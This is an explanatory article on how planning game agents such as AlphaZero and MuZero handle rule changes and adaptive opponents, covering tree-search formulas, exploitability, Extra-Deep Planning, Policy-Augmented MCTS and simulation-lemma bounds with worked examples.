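# How well game-playing agents that plan cope with sudden rule changes and adaptive opponents

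## How does a game agent plan, and what can change while it plays?

Game-playing agents are computer programs that choose moves in games such as chess, Go, poker or Atari video games. Many of the strongest are planners, which simulate possible futures before each move and pick the move with the best simulated outcomes. To compute what follows from a move, a planner uses either a simulator, which contains rules supplied by its programmers, or a learned model, which is a neural network trained to predict the consequences. Other agents use a model-free policy, a trained function that takes an observation and returns an action without simulating any futures.

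Game-playing agents usually train under one fixed set of rules, but the rules can differ when they play. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) uses the "house rules" people adopt in card and board games as its everyday example of abrupt rule change. Opponents also change tactics after losing a few times. How badly a change hurts a planner depends on which of its parts the change makes wrong.

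### Games as decision processes

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of an agent acting in a world. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

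Suppose, for example, that an agent stands at a junction in a small maze. A short corridor on the right leads through a door to the exit, and a long detour on the left leads to the same exit. Both routes start with a one-way gate, so the agent cannot turn back. The states are the cells and the actions are steps. The reward for reaching the exit starts at 1 and shrinks a little with every step, so the corridor is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.6.

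The two-player form of an MDP is a Markov game, in which both players' actions determine what happens next. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that if one player's policy stays fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP whose transitions include the opponent's replies. But if the opponent changes its policy, an agent that treats the opponent as part of the environment faces different transitions, even though the rules are the same.

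### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Chess and Go have far too many futures to examine them all. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible move sequences instead, one simulation at a time, and averages the values found along them. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks, divides each simulation into four phases:

- **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest score under a fixed formula, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
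- **Expansion.** It adds a new position there.
- **Evaluation.** It estimates how good the new position is.
- **Backup.** It carries that estimate back along the path, updating a count and a running average for every move on the way.

An agent's planning budget is the number of simulations, or visits, it runs before a move. When the budget runs out, the agent plays the move with the best average result or, in many programs, the one it tried most often.

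Most of the cleverness sits in the selection formula. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, one per move. Their algorithm, UCT, selects the move

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} \,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the position and $a$ a candidate move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that played $a$ from $s$, $N(s)$ counts the simulations that passed through $s$, and $N(s,a)$ counts those that then played $a$. The positive constant $C_p$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. In two-player games the algorithm flips the sign of $Q$ at the opponent's turns, so the simulated opponent picks the move that is worst for the planner.

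Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. The proof assumes that the simulations come from the same Markov decision process (MDP) the agent is acting in. If the simulations use the wrong rules, the search converges to the best move under those rules, which may not be the best move in the actual game.

Later planners add a prior policy, a network that suggests which moves to try first. The resulting formula goes by the name PUCT. In the version used by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the search selects

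$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right], \qquad C(s) = c_1 + \ln\!\left(1+\frac{N(s)+1}{c_2}\right)$$

$P(s,a)$ is the probability the prior policy gives move $a$, and $N(s)$ is here the total count of all moves from $s$. The factor $C(s)$ sets how much the search explores, with constants $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$. At 800 simulations the logarithm adds only about 0.04 to $c_1$, so $C(s)$ hardly changes for ordinary budgets.

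The factor $P(s,a)$ matters more. UCT divides by a move's visit count, which is zero for an untried move, so the usual implementation tries every move at least once. PUCT doesn't require this. A move with a tiny prior gets a tiny bonus, so a search with a modest budget may never try it.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and agents that do not search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combined this kind of search with deep learning in AlphaZero. A single neural network takes a position and returns move probabilities, which serve as the prior policy, and an estimate of the game's expected outcome, which serves as the value network. It helps to treat these as two networks because their outputs can be wrong independently. The search evaluates new positions with the value network, so it can stop long before the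 game ends.

AlphaZero learns by playing itself, running 800 simulations per move. After each game, training pushes the prior policy towards the moves the search favoured and the value network towards the final result. Both networks therefore learn from games played under one set of rules. The rules themselves are in a separate simulator, which computes the next position, lists the legal moves, and ends and scores the game.

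The network's guidance makes the search very selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated, examined 70 million. Stockfish's search takes the best move for each side at every level, which can pass the largest evaluation error up to the root of the search tree. AlphaZero averages its network's estimates instead, and Silver and colleagues argue that the errors therefore tend to cancel. That is plausible when the errors point in different directions, but a rule change can push many estimates in the same direction, and averaging does not remove an error they share.

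MuZero, the successor that Schrittwieser and colleagues built, keeps the search and drops the supplied rules. Three learned functions take their place:

- The representation function $h$ turns past observations, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, a list of numbers internal to the network.
- The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
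- The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To plan, MuZero applies $h$ once to the current situation, then applies $g$ and $f$ repeatedly as the search tree grows. Training only requires the model to predict rewards, values and move choices accurately over sequences of real moves, five steps long in the published version, so a hidden state need not resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi this way. In Atari games, however, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute this to a less accurate model.

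MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of its search tree, where it can query the real game. Deeper in the tree, it relies on having learned which moves never occur. If a rule change bans a move, MuZero will not play it on the current turn, but many of the futures it simulates can still include that move.

Model-free agents, such as the Atari players DQN and R2D2, estimate the best action directly. A planner limited to a single simulation works similarly, because it just follows its prior policy. MuZero still played Atari well with that limit, but planning mattered much more in Go. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) reports a gain of over 1000 Elo points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional, when thinking time rose from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move. A model-free policy has no separate rules to correct after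 a rule change, so somebody has to change the policy itself, normally by more training.

### Sorting the changes

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit for testing agents in changing environments. It classifies each change by what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change and whether the agent knows the new value.

In the maze, locking the door changes the transitions, charging a toll at the door changes the rewards, and forbidding left turns changes the legal moves. *NovelGym* (2024), a similar toolkit built on a grid world, puts altered actions in a separate category from changes to the layout, the objects and the rules for transforming them. Losing actions can be very damaging. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary chose which actions to remove from agents trained by self-play, mostly in small poker games. In one poker family, its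 advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531, and the agents did not recover with extended training.

Finally, an opponent's tactics can change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish opponents that do not adapt, those that adapt slowly and those that switch abruptly. Adaptive opponents are the most troublesome. They change their play based on what they learn about the agent, either in training beforehand or during the game.

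The timing of a change limits the possible remedies. Keplinger and colleagues distinguish between a single change, several changes within one episode (one complete game), and changes from one episode to the next. There may be time to retrain the networks between games, but during a game the agent has only its thinking time in which to adapt.

The toolkit can notify an agent of a change at three levels of detail: a flag that something has changed, the flag plus the size of the change, or an updated model to plan with. At the lowest level, the planner's model remains a copy of the original environment, so an agent can be told that the rules have changed and still simulate the old ones. Even the updated model describes only the current environment and doesn't include future changes. Opponents rarely give any notice when they change tactics.

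Whether a change counts as new also depends on the agent. *NovelGym* gives the example of a room flipped left to right, which would disrupt an agent that navigates from a memorised layout but may not affect one that steers by distance sensors.

### Three parts that go out of date separately

Suppose somebody locks the corridor door after training. The corridor is now a dead end worth 0, and the detour is still worth 0.6. The old prior policy gives the corridor 95% and the detour 5%. The result depends on which parts of the planner still reflect the open door.

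If the simulator (or learned model) is out of date, simulated steps pass through the locked door and reach the exit. Running more simulations doesn't help, because each one repeats the same mistake.

If the simulator has been updated and the value network is accurate, but the prior policy is outdated, simulations into the corridor return 0. With the PUCT formula above, and untried moves starting at a value of 0, the search spends its first 19 simulations on the corridor before it tries the detour. From then on, the detour scores higher every time. After 50 simulations, the number MuZero used in Atari, the detour has 31 and the corridor has 19, so the planner chooses correctly and the outdated prior has only delayed the search.

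An outdated value network does more harm. The updated simulator correctly blocks the door, but no simulation in the corridor ever ends the game, so each one stops at a cell that the old network values at about 0.9. If the average stays there, the search runs about 240 simulations before it first tries the detour, so a planner limited to 50 never tries it. With an even prior policy, the search would try the detour at once, but it would still compare the detour's 0.6 with the corridor's false 0.9 and choose the dead end. To avoid this, the planner needs a corrected value network or other evidence that the corridor leads nowhere.

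A change can also leave the networks' outputs correct. If the change locks the detour instead, an outdated simulator is wrong about the maze, but the prior policy still favors the right moves and the value network still rates the corridor correctly, so the agent gets out as before.

### Best responses and exploitability

Rule changes arrive without regard to the agent's weaknesses, unless somebody picks them for that purpose. An adaptive opponent goes looking for them, and game theory supplies the measure of how much it can find. A best response is the strategy that does best against one particular fixed opponent. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each half of such a pair is an equilibrium strategy: no opponent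 can push its expected result below a fixed number, the value of the game. The exploitability of a strategy $\pi$ is the shortfall from that number against the worst possible opponent,

$$\varepsilon(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi'} v(\pi,\pi')$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the game for the agent, $v(\pi,\pi')$ is the agent's expected result when the opponent plays $\pi'$, and the minimum occurs when $\pi'$ is a best response. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero.

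An agent's win rate is an average over the opponents it faced, while its exploitability is how much it would lose to the opponent best able to beat it, which may never have entered the tournament. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) compared the two measures in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They computed exact best responses to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, measuring results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. The top-ranked program beat one rival by only 3 units per game, yet its exploitability was 300 and the rival's was 135. Another program, PULPO, won the event for total winnings with an exploitability of 399. By comparison, folding every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win 50. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent without full knowledge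 of a program's strategy would be unlikely to win the whole amount. The pattern also holds for recent planners. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a digital card game, closely matched agents were 28 points apart against a trained best response.

Low exploitability does not guarantee large wins either. Timbers and colleagues point out that the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, which is to choose at random, only ties on average with an opponent who plays rock every time.

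Exploitability is a very coarse measure in chess and Go. A strong chess agent with one losing line that an opponent can reliably force is exactly as exploitable as an agent that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore train an approximate best response and also measure how much training it needs before it starts to win. Their opponent learned to beat an AlphaZero-style Go agent at every planning budget they tried, though finding the exploit took much longer at larger budgets.

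## If a planner is given the new rules, can search make up for outdated networks?

With unlimited simulations, search would make up for outdated networks completely. With the budgets planners have in practice it often can't, and how far it falls short depends mostly on the value network. Suppose somebody updates the simulator as soon as the rules change but has no time to retrain either network. (If the simulator still runs the old rules, extra search only confirms the wrong move.)

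### How simulations outvote a network

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, write the average value of a position $x$ in AlphaZero's search tree as

$$\bar Q(x) = r(x) + \gamma\,\frac{v(x)}{N(x)} + \gamma \sum_a \frac{N(x,a)}{N(x)}\,\bar Q(x,a)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for reaching position $x$, $v(x)$ is the value network's estimate of the position's value, and $\bar Q(x,a)$ is the average value of the position that move $a$ leads to. $N(x)$ and $N(x,a)$ are visit counts, as in the selection formulas. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and shrinks a reward a little for each step needed to reach it.

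The network's estimate is one of the $N(x)$ values being averaged, so it makes up the whole average after one visit and one percent of it after a hundred. The other values come from positions further down the tree, where later visits dilute the network's estimates in the same way. More search therefore moves the network's errors deeper into the tree, until the game ends and the simulator supplies the true result, or until discounting has shrunk the errors to almost nothing. An outdated prior policy only delays the search, as it did at the locked corridor.

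But the number of simulations needed grows quickly with depth. In a maze with four moves per cell, searching every path 20 moves ahead takes about a trillion simulations. A planner limited to a hundred simulations looks only a few moves ahead and relies on the network for the rest. In the thesis *Change of Plans! Adaptive AlphaZero Planning Methods for Novel Test Environments*, a longer account of the same work, Tamassia (2025) adds that exploration keeps search trees shallow and that most programs discard the tree after every move. As a result, the agent may not discover an obstacle until it reaches the cell beside it.

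### Bumping into a shut door

Search may not make up for an outdated network even when the agent is right next to what changed. Tamassia and Böhmer describe an agent that keeps bumping into a closed door that was open during training. Bumping into the door carries no penalty and leaves the agent where it was, so only discounting lowers the network's false estimate.

A made-up example shows how slow this is. The network still assigns a value of 0.8 to the cell in front of the door, as if the door were open. The only alternative is a detour, worth 0.3 from where the agent stands, and the discount factor is 0.95. The search is greedy, so it always follows the move with the highest average value, with no exploration bonus. For simplicity, we assume the search has the detour's value from the start.

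The first simulation pushes the door, lands in the same cell and records $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. That beats 0.3, so the second simulation pushes the door twice, the third pushes it three times, and so on. The simulation that ends after $k$ bumps records $0.8 \times 0.95^k$, and after $n$ simulations the average for pushing the door is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} 0.8 \times 0.95^k = \frac{15.2\,(1-0.95^n)}{n}$$

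| Simulations | Value at the end of the chain | Average for pushing the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 10 | 0.479 | 0.610 |
| 20 | 0.287 | 0.488 |
| 30 | 0.172 | 0.398 |
| 46 | 0.076 | 0.299 |

The end of the chain becomes worth less than the detour at depth 20 (at depth 19 it is still worth 0.302). The average doesn't fall below the detour's value until simulation 46, because it still includes the high early estimates. The search then switches to the detour.

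If the agent plays the move with the most visits, it still chooses the door, which has 46. The detour needs 47 visits to overtake it, for a total of 93 simulations. With a smaller budget and a new search tree every turn, the agent keeps bumping into the door until the episode ends.

These counts depend heavily on the discount. With a discount of 0.99, the average takes 241 simulations to fall below 0.3, and with no discounting it never falls.

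Keeping the tree from one turn to the next helps only partly. By the same arithmetic, it lowers the number of simulations the agent needs per move to get away from 93 to 48. When the agent bumps, the search keeps the part of the tree below the bump and discards its simulations of the detour, so the next search starts with earlier simulations of bumping but none of the detour.

A fix that takes much less computation is to compare each new position with the earlier ones on the same path. The first bump leads back to a cell already on the path, so the search bars that move after that. In the thesis's version, the search also records a value of zero for the repeated position. The detour then gets two simulations and the bump only one, so three simulations are enough.

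The first bump was already evidence that something was wrong, but averaging hid it. Tamassia's thesis tries to use that evidence directly. The agent runs its old policy in the new simulator, adds the rewards along the way to the discounted network value at the end, and divides the total by the network's original estimate. If the estimates are accurate, the ratio is 1 on an unchanged route and falls to $\gamma^k$ after $k$ bumps. With a discount of 0.95 and a tolerance of one percent, a single bump is enough to signal a change.

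Real value networks are less accurate, and in Tamassia's 16-by-16 grids they badly underestimated cells far from the goal. The total therefore rose as the agent moved forward, which hid the obstacle. Comparing the total with the highest one so far on the route, instead of the first, detected and located obstacles much more accurately. Tamassia also points out that anyone who still has the old simulator needs none of this, since running the same moves in the old and new simulators shows exactly where they differ.

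### Extra-Deep Planning

Tamassia and Böhmer's Extra-Deep Planning combines three changes to AlphaZero's search and leaves the networks unchanged. Selection is greedy, so simulations go deep instead of wide. The agent keeps the relevant part of its tree after each move, choosing the deepest subtree if several match its current position. To prevent loops, the search blocks any move that returns to a position already on the path.

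The tests used 8-by-8 mazes in which the agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right. Each maze has two horizontal walls, each with a gap at its left or right end. Tamassia and Böhmer trained networks on two layouts, one with the first gap on the left and the second on the right, and the other its mirror image. Then they moved one or both gaps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, hitting a wall carries no penalty, the discount factor is 0.95, and an episode ends without reward after 100 steps. They trained ten networks per layout from different random seeds and evaluated each network with ten more seeds.

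Extra-Deep Planning did better in every changed maze than two forms of standard AlphaZero, one using the prior policy (PUCT) and one ignoring it (UCT). The gap was widest in the inverted mazes, where both openings had switched sides and the entire old route was wrong. Standard AlphaZero hardly improved there even with a relatively large budget, while Extra-Deep Planning found near-optimal routes with a small one.

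Two details suggest that the value network was the main obstacle. Ignoring the prior policy helped in some of the mazes with one moved gap, but AlphaZero still lagged far behind. Tamassia and Böhmer had also tuned the exploration constant for both baselines, which did best at 0 or 0.1. The baselines were therefore already greedy or nearly so, and this wasn't enough to get them through the mazes.

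The ablation, in which Tamassia and Böhmer undid one change at a time in the inverted mazes, supports this. Restoring exploration hurt performance at small budgets and mattered less at large ones. Discarding the tree each turn hurt more, but this effect also shrank as the budget grew. Without loop blocking, performance fell to zero or close to it at every budget. To test whether more search would eventually work, they placed an agent near a wall and let it build a tree of 512 positions. Without loop blocking, the simulations clustered in the corner where the gap used to be and never got past the wall. With it, they spread through the maze and reached the goal many times.

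This is strong evidence about a narrow class of problems. The mazes are small and deterministic, the agent sees everything, and the only change happens before the episode starts. Tamassia and Böhmer warn that keeping the tree could become useless or harmful if the environment keeps changing, because the old simulations would be based on rules that no longer hold. In continuous environments, someone also has to decide how close two positions must be to count as the same.

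Loop blocking also helps only when positions can repeat. They often do in a maze, but in a game where every move adds a piece to the board, they never do, so loop blocking has nothing to prune. Greedy search can also overlook new shortcuts. If a shortcut starts some way off the old route, the old network gives it a low value, and after trying it once, a greedy search returns to it only if everything else turns out worse. Greedy search is therefore better suited to cases where a familiar route has closed than to cases where a new one has opened.

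### Mixing old action values with new simulations

Policy-Augmented MCTS runs a plain Monte Carlo tree search under the new rules. The search uses no networks and evaluates positions by playing random moves from them, so old knowledge doesn't affect the evaluations. The planner then combines the search results with the values that a model-free agent learned under the old rules.

The first version, by Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and Dubey (2022), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search*, did the mixing inside the tree, at every selection step. The second, by Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, leaves the search alone and mixes once at the end, which worked at least as well. The agent plays

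$$\arg\max_a \left[\, \alpha\, Q_0(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\, \bar G_t(s,a) \,\right]$$

where $Q_0(s,a)$ is the old value of action $a$ in state $s$ and $\bar G_t(s,a)$ is the new search's estimate. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the agent follows its old values and at 0 it is a plain tree search. The old values are precise but possibly wrong, and the search estimates are right on average but noisy when the budget is small.

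Pettet and colleagues prove a condition under which the mixture picks the best action. Let $\epsilon$ be the most by which any old value differs from the true new one, $\delta$ the largest error in the search's estimates, and $\psi_t$ the true gap between the best and second-best actions under the new rules. The choice is correct whenever

$$\alpha\epsilon + (1-\alpha)\delta \le \frac{\psi_t}{2}$$

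If the old values are off by at most 0.3, the search by at most 0.1, and the best action leads by 0.4, any $\alpha$ up to 0.5 is safe. By a companion result, an agent playing this way for a whole episode loses at most $2(\alpha\epsilon + (1-\alpha)\delta)/(1-\gamma)$ compared with perfect play.

The condition makes sense, but it explains little about why mixing should help. Its left side is a weighted average of two errors, so it is always smallest when all the weight is on the source with the smaller error. If a mixture is more accurate than both sources, that is because their errors partly cancel, which a worst-case bound doesn't capture.

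It is also hard to use. Pettet and colleagues bound the drift in the old values by

$$\epsilon = \frac{\gamma\,\eta\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R$ is the largest reward and $\eta$ measures how much the rules changed. To get $\eta$, one adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of every next state after an action, and takes the largest total over all states and actions. They call the bound loose, and it is. One of their test environments is Frozen Lake, a small grid of ice with holes in it. When the ice goes from never slippery to as slippery as they made it, $\eta$ is 4/3. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the old values could be off by up to 13,200, in a game where no value exceeds 1.

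The agent doesn't know the gap $\psi_t$ when it has to act, so Pettet and colleagues replace it with a quantity computed from the old values. This is a mistake, because the quantity is an upper limit on the gap and the argument needs a lower one. The resulting condition always holds at $\alpha = 1$, which would mean that the outdated values always pick the right action. With the correct limit, the condition can hold only when the old best action is still the best, in which case search is unnecessary.

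In practice, the agent chooses $\alpha$ by trying several weights in the updated simulator with a small number of search iterations and keeping the one that scores best. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a hinged pole upright, 25 iterations led to nearly the same choice as 100. Testing the weights took 80 seconds, compared with about seven minutes to retrain the model-free agent and almost nine hours to retrain AlphaZero.

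Pettet and colleagues compared the method with each of its two components and with AlphaZero, and gave all the planners the new rules. In CartPole, agents score one point per time step, up to 2,500, and they had trained with normal gravity (9.8 m/s²) and a 0.1 kg pole. In Frozen Lake, the maximum score is 1, and the agents had trained on ice where they never slipped.

| Change | Old values alone | Plain MCTS | AlphaZero | Policy-Augmented MCTS |
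|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| CartPole, gravity 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| CartPole, pole 1.0 kg | 500 | 893 | 1,340 | 2,500 |
| CartPole, pole 1.2 kg | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| CartPole, pole 1.3 kg | 475 | 904 | 1,346 | 904 |
| Frozen Lake, 83% control | 0.830 | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.830 |
| Frozen Lake, 43% control | 0.260 | 0.764 | 0.235 | 0.796 |
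| Frozen Lake, 33% control | 0.120 | 0.866 | 0.114 | 0.936 |

At gravity 50, the old values were useless on their own and plain search was mediocre, but the mixture of the two got a perfect score. AlphaZero also reached the maximum, but it needed about three times as many iterations. With the heavier poles of 1.2 and 1.3 kg, AlphaZero did better than the mixture.

Policy-Augmented MCTS was also tested on a grid with a cliff edge and a simulated moon landing. Across all four environments, it beat both of its components, plain search and the old values, in seven of 17 changed settings and equalled the better one in the other ten. Much of its strength therefore lies in choosing which component to rely on. That is still useful, because plain search was the right choice on the cliff grid and the old values were right in the moon landing. (AlphaZero did very badly in the moon landing, but its training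 there had never converged, so the result is not evidence about rule changes.) The 2022 version of Policy-Augmented MCTS had a similar limit. When the cart's mass rose from 1 kg to 25 kg, none of the weightings tested was clearly better than plain search.

The bottom row of the table is the most informative about outdated networks. On the slipperiest ice, AlphaZero scored 0.114, slightly less than the old values did without search, while a tree search with no networks scored 0.866. The lake's layout helps explain these scores. The lake has nine cells, with a hole immediately to the right of the start. On this ice, each move goes in the chosen direction, to its left or to its right, with a probability of one third each. Down was the only good first move on the old ice, but on the new ice it slides the agent into the hole a third of the time. Moving left, against the edge of the lake, is safe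 because the agent either stays put or slides down, towards the goal.

A search with the correct simulator can discover this if it also evaluates positions under the new rules, for example by playing randomly to the end. Pettet and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero failed because its evaluations came from a network trained before the ice changed.

An outdated value network is still worth keeping after a rule change when random play gives even less information about the position. Tamassia reports that in early trials on changed grids, plain tree search stayed far from optimal even with large budgets. The goal there is the only reward, and a random walk seldom finds it on a large grid, though it often does on a lake of nine cells.

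### Training on more than one board

All of these methods use the old networks. Another approach is to train networks that depend less on one set of conditions. Trudeau (2023) notes that AlphaZero's search needs accurate values for the positions in its tree, and that their accuracy depends on which positions came up in training. Self-play always begins from the same starting position, which narrows the range of positions seen in training.

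*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) was an early test of this question in a two-player game. Players try to get four in a row on a 7-by-7 board where a brick blocks one square. If the board fills up, the second player wins, but the first player can force a win wherever the brick is. Tan and Motani trained AlphaZero for two weeks with the brick in the centre, then moved the brick one square diagonally. The opponent was a conventional program that looks two moves ahead and scores positions with a handmade formula.

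AlphaZero won all 100 games as first player with the brick in the centre, even with its search switched off, but lost all 100 with the brick moved. Raising the search budget from 100 simulations per move to 1,000 made no difference. This is probably because there are 48 possible first moves and 47 replies to each, so 1,000 simulations can't try every two-move sequence even once, and beyond that the search relies on the old networks. The all-or-nothing scores also suggest that the games largely repeated one another, so the 100 losses may reflect a single bad line of play.

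Tan and Motani ran a broader, more useful test. Agents that had trained on one, two or three brick positions played ten games from each of the 49 possible positions. The table gives AlphaZero's win rate as first player.

| Brick positions in training | 100 simulations per move | 1,000 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

More search helps a great deal here. Running ten times as many simulations helped the agent more than adding a second training position, though less than adding both a second and a third. It also increased the time per move from 6 seconds to 55, while training on more positions adds no time once training is over. The added positions also fixed the case that more search could not, as the agents trained on two or three positions won all 100 games on the board where the original agent had lost every one.

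Tan and Motani also report that plain tree search, with 10,000 simulations and no networks, won 51 of 100 games against the same opponent on the changed board. By that result, searching with the outdated networks would again be worse than searching without any. But the reported scores for plain search are identical on both boards in every pairing, which is very unlikely if the runs were separate and random, so the figure warrants some caution.

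The extra training boards varied the brick's position, which was also what changed later, so an agent that had practised with the brick in three places had some preparation for a fourth. Tan and Motani did not test the agent on a different kind of change, such as a rule that requires five in a row.

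## What happens when a planner keeps simulating the old rules?

A planner that keeps simulating the old rules picks moves that are good under those rules but may be bad under the new ones. How much its performance suffers depends on how often its plans involve the rules that changed, and searching more can make it perform even worse. Most remedies make the agent plan for worse outcomes than its simulator predicts. This helps when the game has become more dangerous, but can give up a lot of reward when it hasn't.

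### How wrong can the values get?

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in a wrong model can be from its value in the real game. Suppose the agent follows one fixed policy. Let $P(s'|s)$ be the probability, under the new rules, that state $s'$ follows state $s$, and let $\hat P(s'|s)$ be the same probability in the outdated simulator. The reward $r(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and hasn't changed. The policy's true value $V$ and its simulated value $\hat V$ satisfy

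$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\,V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,\hat V(s')$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\big]\,V(s')$$

The first sum carries back errors about later states. If $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state, this sum contributes at most $\gamma\Delta$. The second sum is the error from a single wrong step. Let $\delta$ be the largest total-variation distance between the two sets of transitions, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $\delta$ changes the average by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

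$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, no value can exceed 20. If the simulator is off by 0.01 per step, one wrong step changes the value by at most $0.95 \times 0.01 \times 20 = 0.19$. Over all future steps, this error can add up to 20 times as much, or 3.8. An error of 0.01 in the rewards would add only 0.2.

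The bound is somewhat pessimistic, because it lets the simulator misplace another $\delta$ of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the real and simulated futures still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\delta)^t$, which gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

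No smaller bound is possible. In the worst case, the real game gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, while in the model each step has a probability $\delta$ of leading to a state that gives no reward. The table compares the two bounds for a discount factor of 0.95.

| Error per step | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 95 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 380 | 19 |

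The bottom row applies to a locked door. The old simulator always predicts that the agent walks through, but the real door always stops it. The lemma uses the largest error anywhere in the game, so its bound allows almost any value, even if the simulator is right about every other cell. The lemma is informative about a simulator that is slightly wrong everywhere, but most rule changes make it badly wrong in a few places. How much the agent's performance suffers then depends on whether its plans go through those places.

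Lobel and Parr also show that an agent following the best policy for the wrong model loses at most twice the value error, compared with perfect play. At an error of 0.01 per step, the loss is at most about 6.4 out of 20.

### Why looking further ahead can make play worse

Suppose a coin worth 0.3 lies three steps to an agent's left, and a chest worth 1 lies eight steps to its right, behind a door. The door was locked after training, but it is still open in the agent's simulator. If the agent searches three steps ahead, it finds only the coin and takes it. If it searches eight steps ahead, it finds the chest, walks to the locked door and gets nothing. Replanning after each move doesn't help, because each new plan uses the same simulator, where the door is open.

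Replanning does help with small random errors, since the agent starts each new search from the state it actually reached. Errors accumulate only within a search. If the simulator is off by 0.01 per step, a simulated future still matches the real one after 20 steps with a probability of at least 82%. At 0.1 per step, this minimum falls to 12%.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out this trade-off for models estimated from data. The agent's score uses a discount factor $\gamma_e$, but it may plan with a smaller one, $\gamma$, which makes it look roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. With $n$ observations of each action in each state, and rewards of at most 1, the loss compared with perfect play is, with probability at least $1-\kappa$, no more than

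$$\frac{\gamma_e - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\kappa}}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ count the states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ counts the policies that could be optimal under some set of transitions. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the loss from planning with the wrong model. It grows with $\gamma$, partly because a planner that looks further ahead has more policies to choose from and can overfit to the model's mistakes. In experiments on random MDPs with ten states and two actions, the best planning discount was often below the true discount of 0.99, and it rose as the model improved.

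*HaM-World* (2026) reports that the best horizon for planning with its learned model was between 6 and 14 steps on four control tasks. Extending the horizon from 6 to 20 steps lowered the score on three of the tasks, by 8.8% to 85.8%, and took three to five times as much computation.

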